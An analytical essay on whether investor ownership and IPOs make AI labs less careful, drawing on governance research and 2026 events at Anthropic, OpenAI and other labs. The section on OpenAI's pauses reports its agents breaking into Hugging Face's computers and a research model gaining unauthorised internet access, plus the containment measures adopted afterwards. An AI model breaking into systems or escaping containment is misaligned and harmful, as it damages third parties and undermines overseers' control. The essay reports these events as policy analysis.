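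*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examines American companies whose shares carried unequal votes between 1995 and 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the claim on profits. The companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. The estimates were similar but less certain when the researchers allowed for the possibility that a company's prospects affect its choice of share structure.

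A company's age may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies at their IPO, but that the advantage faded over roughly six to nine years, perhaps because a founder's vision is most valuable when a company is young. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders extend them. Anthropic's arrangement depends instead on how many founders stay, and could easily last for decades.

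All of this research measures value to shareholders, so it can't tell us whether founder control prevents accidents. A later paper by Bebchuk and Kastiel, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), is more useful here. It considers people who control a company while owning very little of it. If they own a fraction *s* of the company and value some personal benefit at *b* dollars, they will accept any plan that costs the company less than

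*b* ÷ *s*.

Suppose being first to build a much more capable model is worth $100 million to Anthropic's founders, apart from any profit. If they own an eighth of the company, they would accept a plan that costs the company up to $800 million. If they then give away 80% of their shares, they would accept a cost of up to $4 billion.

The same arithmetic applies if the founders value caution. Founders who would pay $100 million of their own money to avoid a dangerous release would give up $800 million of the company's profit now, and $4 billion after the donations. So a smaller stake gives more weight to whatever the founders care about besides money, whether that is safety or winning. The effect is weaker if they care as much about the charities receiving their shares as about their own wealth.

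### Zuckerberg and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg has around 61% of the votes at Meta and a claim on around 13% of its profits, about the same as Anthropic's founders have together at Anthropic. Most of the votes he doesn't control have repeatedly gone to proposals for one vote per share, but every proposal has failed. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he can also choose the whole board.

Yet Zuckerberg responded to investors in 2022. Meta was spending heavily on virtual reality while its revenue was falling, and its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year. In October the investment firm Altimeter, which owned only about 0.1% of Meta, published a letter asking the company to cut a fifth of its staff and spend much less on virtual reality. Two weeks later, Meta said it would lay off 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce, and it cut another 10,000 jobs the following year.

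The letter may not have caused the cuts, since falling revenue gave Zuckerberg his own reasons to make them. But he had enough votes to ignore the share price and apparently didn't want to. Extra votes don't stop a low share price from hurting staff pay and fundraising. Altimeter later co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, so Anthropic already has a shareholder that has made this kind of argument before.

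Zuckerberg kept funding the project he cared about most, even as the division that makes Meta's virtual-reality products lost $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024. A founder who felt as strongly about safety testing could use voting control to protect it through years of shareholder complaints. Work that the founder cared less about might be among the first to be cut.

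Elon Musk has even stronger control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Before the two companies merged, the press reported that he held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and about 42% of its equity. Neither SpaceX nor Meta has a body like Anthropic's trust that can choose most of the directors against the founder's wishes.

Musk also shows that a founder's stated fears don't reliably predict what the founder will do. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He incorporated xAI the same month, and a year later the company quietly dropped its benefit corporation status.

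Founder control is also too common among the leading labs to explain why one is more careful than another. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Of the companies that make the best-known American models, OpenAI is the main one whose founders don't control the shareholder vote.

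## What the labs did on safety as their investors changed

Anthropic loosened its safety rules most sharply in February 2026, nine months before its IPO, and OpenAI paused its most advanced work twice while it was private and still raising money. This record doesn't fit a simple pattern of labs being careful until they go public and careless afterward, but it is compatible with subtler effects, such as a lab starting to change once it expects to go public.

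| Date (2026) | Decision | Owners at the time | Cost or saving | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone | Private: founders, staff, suppliers, funds | Avoids a possible halt in growth | Competition, weak tests, little regulation |
| Late February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | The same | Federal business, perhaps billions in other sales | Politics, the founders' convictions |
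| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release | The same | Lost sales of unknown size | New hacking abilities, scarce chips |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Private, with a board the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Two weeks of some research | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September 11 | Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 | The same | Later access to stock-market money | Valuation, readiness |
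| September 20 | OpenAI pauses work on its strongest models until October 1 | The same | Up to 11 days' delay | A containment failure, legal exposure |
| October 9 | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | The same | Loss of experienced staff | Disputed |
| October 15 | Anthropic gives METR staff inside access | Private, 11 days before its prospectus appeared | Staff time, possible bad publicity | Competition for trust, expected regulation |
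| Mid-November | OpenAI signs up four embedded assessors | Private | Much the same | Anthropic's example, the summer's incidents |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Listed for seven trading days | A later next model | Unfinished safety work |

### Two decisions in one week

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. Under the original version, Anthropic would have to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical history of the policy, calls this pause "implicit" because it followed from the rules without being promised outright. Anthropic also reserved the right to change course if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Employees nonetheless told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

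In October 2024, the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some numerical limits with looser descriptions. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The third version, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Time reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told the magazine that stopping while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone.

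The change saved Anthropic no money right away, because no pause was under way, but it let the company avoid pauses it might otherwise have had to make. If a three-month pause had delayed the company's growth by three months, third-quarter revenue would have been about $11.6 billion, the same as in the second quarter, instead of $16.8 billion.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* stresses that Anthropic took each step at a higher valuation. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* similarly observes that the commitment was in place at a valuation of $183 billion and gone by $380 billion, though it does not guess at motives. The pattern is real but is very weak evidence about causes. Anthropic's valuation rose at every funding round in those years, so anything the company did more than once happened at a higher valuation the second time, including withholding Mythos and letting in outside evaluators.

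Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a crisis point within days of the policy change. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's supply-chain designation could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic's refusal was narrower than it may sound. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude during its war on Iran. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers, since Claude briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

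Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging executives to calm the dispute. This supports the second step of the argument, that shareholders' wishes reach managers. Here the pressure came from investors in a private company, who are supposed to be patient, and Anthropic went to court despite it.

Anthropic therefore made one decision that favored growth and one that put growth at risk in the same week. Its shareholders were the same for both, so its investor base can't explain the difference. The company's beliefs about each case might explain it. Its leaders thought that pausing would achieve nothing if other labs continued, but apparently thought that refusing would achieve something even if no other lab joined them.

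In April, Anthropic said that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It supplied the model to about 40 organizations so they could fix their systems first. Anthropic was short of chips that spring, and a very large model is expensive to run, so limiting the release may have lost it fewer sales than it seems.

### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and it published the full document on October 26. In it, the company warns of existential risk and, as Nolan notes, acknowledges such concern even "within our organization". Mowshowitz complains that the warning is brief and in the passive voice, and that the filing mostly treats models' failure to behave as intended as an ordinary engineering problem.

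*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns that it might realize only afterward that its development had sped up sharply. Amodei's listing-day promise to take as long as safety requires therefore depends on the company noticing when its confidence is no longer justified.

The prospectus also warns investors about lost profits. According to Sharma, it says safety assessments may lead the company to delay a release, restrict access to a model or keep it from general use. This gives managers some protection, because a shareholder who bought at $83 after reading that warning would struggle to argue that a delay came as a surprise, and investors who couldn't accept it were free not to buy. Anthropic also asked buyers to see the shares as a chance to join a larger cause and not just as a trade, according to 观察者网's *Anthropic，以“救世主”为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026),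 a translation of an MIT Technology Review article. The heavy same-day selling by individuals suggests that many of them bought the shares just to trade them.

Anthropic's prospectus commits it to much less on slowing down than Amodei pledged. Mowshowitz reads it as committing Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but requiring any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. These positions are compatible with Amodei's pledge only if the company never has to choose between being confident that a model is safe and keeping up with rivals.

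According to Sharma, the current policy has Amodei and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals already create similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trust a say over one important kind of release, though that say depends on a policy Anthropic has rewritten before.

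A listed company may also have new reasons to say less about AI's dangers. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harms to everyone else. A lawyer worried about litigation would probably advise against publishing one.

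### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed IPO

OpenAI filed its own draft prospectus confidentially in June. By the end of the summer, its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had led to a Senate investigation. On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores (Axios, August).

The second pause was more serious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a research model gained limited internet access, and that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

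OpenAI hasn't published what the pause cost, but its revenue growth can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Its annualized revenue rose 20% between June and July, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. If revenue kept growing at that rate and the pause delayed all of that growth by 11 days, revenue on any later date would be about 6% lower than without the pause. The actual cost is probably much smaller, since OpenAI kept earning money from the models already on sale.

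OpenAI's shareholders at the time included Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia, its staff and the Foundation. None is known to have asked for the pauses or objected to them. The Foundation's safety committee had the power to demand them, but the containment failures are enough to explain the pauses. OpenAI had just let its agents break into another company's computers, and no matter who owned its shares, it faced lawsuits and regulation if that happened again.

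Between the two pauses, Altman told Fortune that concerns about safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said he was happy to do the safety work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). This is about as close as the head of a lab has come to endorsing the argument that stock-market investors make caution harder.

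There are reasons to discount the safety explanation for the delay. In *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, Stan (2026) points out that the 2027 date had been circulating for months with different explanations. In June, Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI's finance chief had earlier told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Altman was also talking about an IPO just as his main rival prepared for one. Stan fairly concludes that none of this makes the safety explanation untrue, and the pause that began nine days after the interview suggests that the safety problems were real. But safety can't have been the original reason for the delay, because the delay was already planned.

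On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. The Associated Press reported that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus, which gives it extra legal reasons to control information, but nobody has produced evidence that the planned IPO played a part in the firings.

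Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements to give inside access to METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. On October 15, Anthropic had announced similar access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

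Inside access matters for the argument about shareholders because Stein's model depends on investors being unable to see when a lab cuts back. A lab would be less tempted to halve its testing time if an evaluator could report it. The two labs adopted nearly the same measure within about a month of each other, although one was about to go public and the other had just decided not to. That looks more like competition for trust than an effect of ownership.

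### Companies with other owners

Google has been publicly traded since 2004. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018, it let a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled the shareholder vote both times, so the reversal more likely came from other changes, such as those in the US government's attitude, the competition for military contracts and the influence of protesting staff.

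Google, like some private labs, has also been late to publish safety information. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. xAI, which was privately owned, launched Grok 4 that July and published a safety report on it the following month.

Meta, which went public in 2012, published a safety framework in February 2025 under which it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce a catastrophic risk. As written, this was much like the commitment Anthropic dropped a year later. But in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Google, whose parent company is also publicly traded, signed the whole code, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

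xAI had a poor record before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In the preceding weeks, people had used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. Former employees told The Verge soon after the merger that the company neglected safety, but they were mostly describing the period before it. Any later change would be hard to credit to the stock market anyway, because Elon Musk was in charge throughout.

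Zhipu and MiniMax have been listed for almost a year, much longer than Anthropic. Neither is known to have announced a safety decision as costly as those in the table, before or after its IPO. Zhipu promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it hadn't by the end of 2025, when it was still private. Chinese regulation and competition from other cheap models probably matter more to both companies than their new shareholders do.

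### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used the American school scale, where a C is 2 points and a D is 1.

| Company | Grade | Owners when graded | Change in 2026 |
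|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | Private | Listed in November |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | Private | Still private |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | Listed parent | None |
| xAI | D (1.17) | Private | Joined SpaceX, which listed in June |
| Zhipu | D (1.12) | Private | Listed in January |
| Meta | D (1.10) | Listed | None |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | Private | Still private |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | Listed parent | None |

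The five privately owned companies average 1.66 and the three with listed owners average 1.39. That gap of 0.27 is much smaller than the differences within each group, since the private companies alone range from 1.02 to 2.67. Three companies picked at random from the eight would average 1.39 or lower about one time in five. The gap between American and Chinese companies is three times as large, with averages of 1.87 and 1.04.

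The index also depends partly on ownership, because one indicator concerns a company's legal structure and mandate. Being a public benefit corporation or having a controlling nonprofit can therefore raise a lab's grade even if it doesn't change what the lab does. And the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, which favors those that write a lot about safety. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

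SaferAI's 2025 ratings, which concentrate on risk management, give a slightly different order: Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Meta and Google DeepMind, the two labs whose parent companies have long been publicly traded, have swapped places.

Both sets of ratings predate every decision in the first table, so they can't show whether the labs became more or less careful in 2026. Even a new edition would have trouble separating the effects of an IPO from those of everything else that happened that year.

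### Could investors still be the cause?

Competition explains the loosened promises better than stock-market listing does, because labs with three different corporate structures all made their promises depend on what other developers did. Google DeepMind, part of a listed conglomerate, cautioned in its February 2025 framework that one developer's security measures are worth much less if others don't adopt them. That April, OpenAI, then a capped-profit company, said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, a private benefit corporation, also made its promises conditional on other developers' actions in 2026.

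The timing suggests a second cause. A promise to stop is easy to keep while models are too weak to trigger it, but it gets harder to keep every month as they improve. A company that never really meant to stop will discover this at about the time the promise starts to matter. Anthropic would have faced that problem in early 2026 no matter who owned it.

But competitive pressure and investor pressure overlap, because a lab that falls behind loses customers and then finds it harder to raise money. If private investors fund only the leaders, a lab may be unable to afford a pause, even if those investors never mention safety. So the events of February are evidence against the claim that *new kinds* of shareholder made Anthropic less careful, but much weaker evidence against the claim that dependence on outside money did.

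The prospect of an IPO could also affect a lab. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one, although the company said it hadn't decided whether to list. Anthropic changed its policy 12 weeks after that report and filed its draft prospectus 14 weeks later. A company preparing to list has a plausible reason to drop a promise to pause training. If it kept the promise, it would have to warn investors that its own rules might force it to stop, and shareholders could sue if it advertised the rule and then ignored it.

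The rest of the record fits this explanation less well. A company mainly concerned with pleasing future shareholders would be unlikely to start a dispute with the US government three months before filing for an IPO. OpenAI's two pauses came after it had filed, so the prospect of going public didn't prevent them.

A lab that expects new investors could favor safety measures that outsiders can see and cut those they can't. Inside access for evaluators, announced 11 days before a prospectus appears, fits that idea very well, but it also fits a sincere attempt to be more careful. A sincere lab would do more of the testing that outsiders can't see, and the evaluators are now in the best position to find out how much it does.

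### What the critics blame

On November 18, the day Anthropic set its IPO price, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signers by November 24. The shares still sold above the planned price range, though investors had placed most of their orders before the statement appeared.

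The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also criticize the company for dropping its commitment to pause. Both complaints are about choices the company made before the public owned any of its shares.

Other critics also mostly blame the founders' beliefs. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), argues that a company that chooses to build such a dangerous technology takes on a duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to make building it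 necessary. His objection would apply equally if Anthropic had never sold shares.

Some press critics predict that shareholders will cause trouble. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, who compares the company with Facebook after its 2012 IPO. In her account, Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about connecting people while he added harmful features that kept users scrolling. Zuckerberg controlled the votes then, as Anthropic's founders do now, so if she is right about Facebook, voting control is a weak defense against shareholder pressure.

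The same article quotes Jasmine Sun of The New York Times, who expects Anthropic to spend its IPO money on computing power so that it can reach recursive self-improvement before its rivals. If that happens, the IPO could increase the danger even if no shareholder ever complains about a delay, because the added danger would come from how Anthropic spends the money.

Anthropic replied to Nolan that it wants a "race to the top on safety", in which labs compete to be careful and still succeed commercially. The spread of embedded evaluators in October and November is a good example. But labs can also copy each other's less careful practices, as they did with promises that lapse when rivals don't match them.

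### Sixteen days on the stock market

By December 5, Anthropic had been listed for 16 days, 11 of them trading days. It hadn't yet reported results as a listed company or held a shareholder meeting. Its main safety decision in that time was to delay training its next model. Critics of the IPO had feared the opposite, but no customer was waiting for that model yet.

Counting decisions won't settle the question for a long time. Suppose half of a lab's costly safety decisions favored speed before its IPO and 70% did afterward. Even to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large, a study would need about 93 decisions from each period. The table above contains ten, from two labs over nearly a year. Board minutes disclosed in a lawsuit would probably reveal more, and much sooner, if they showed why directors approved or refused a single delay.
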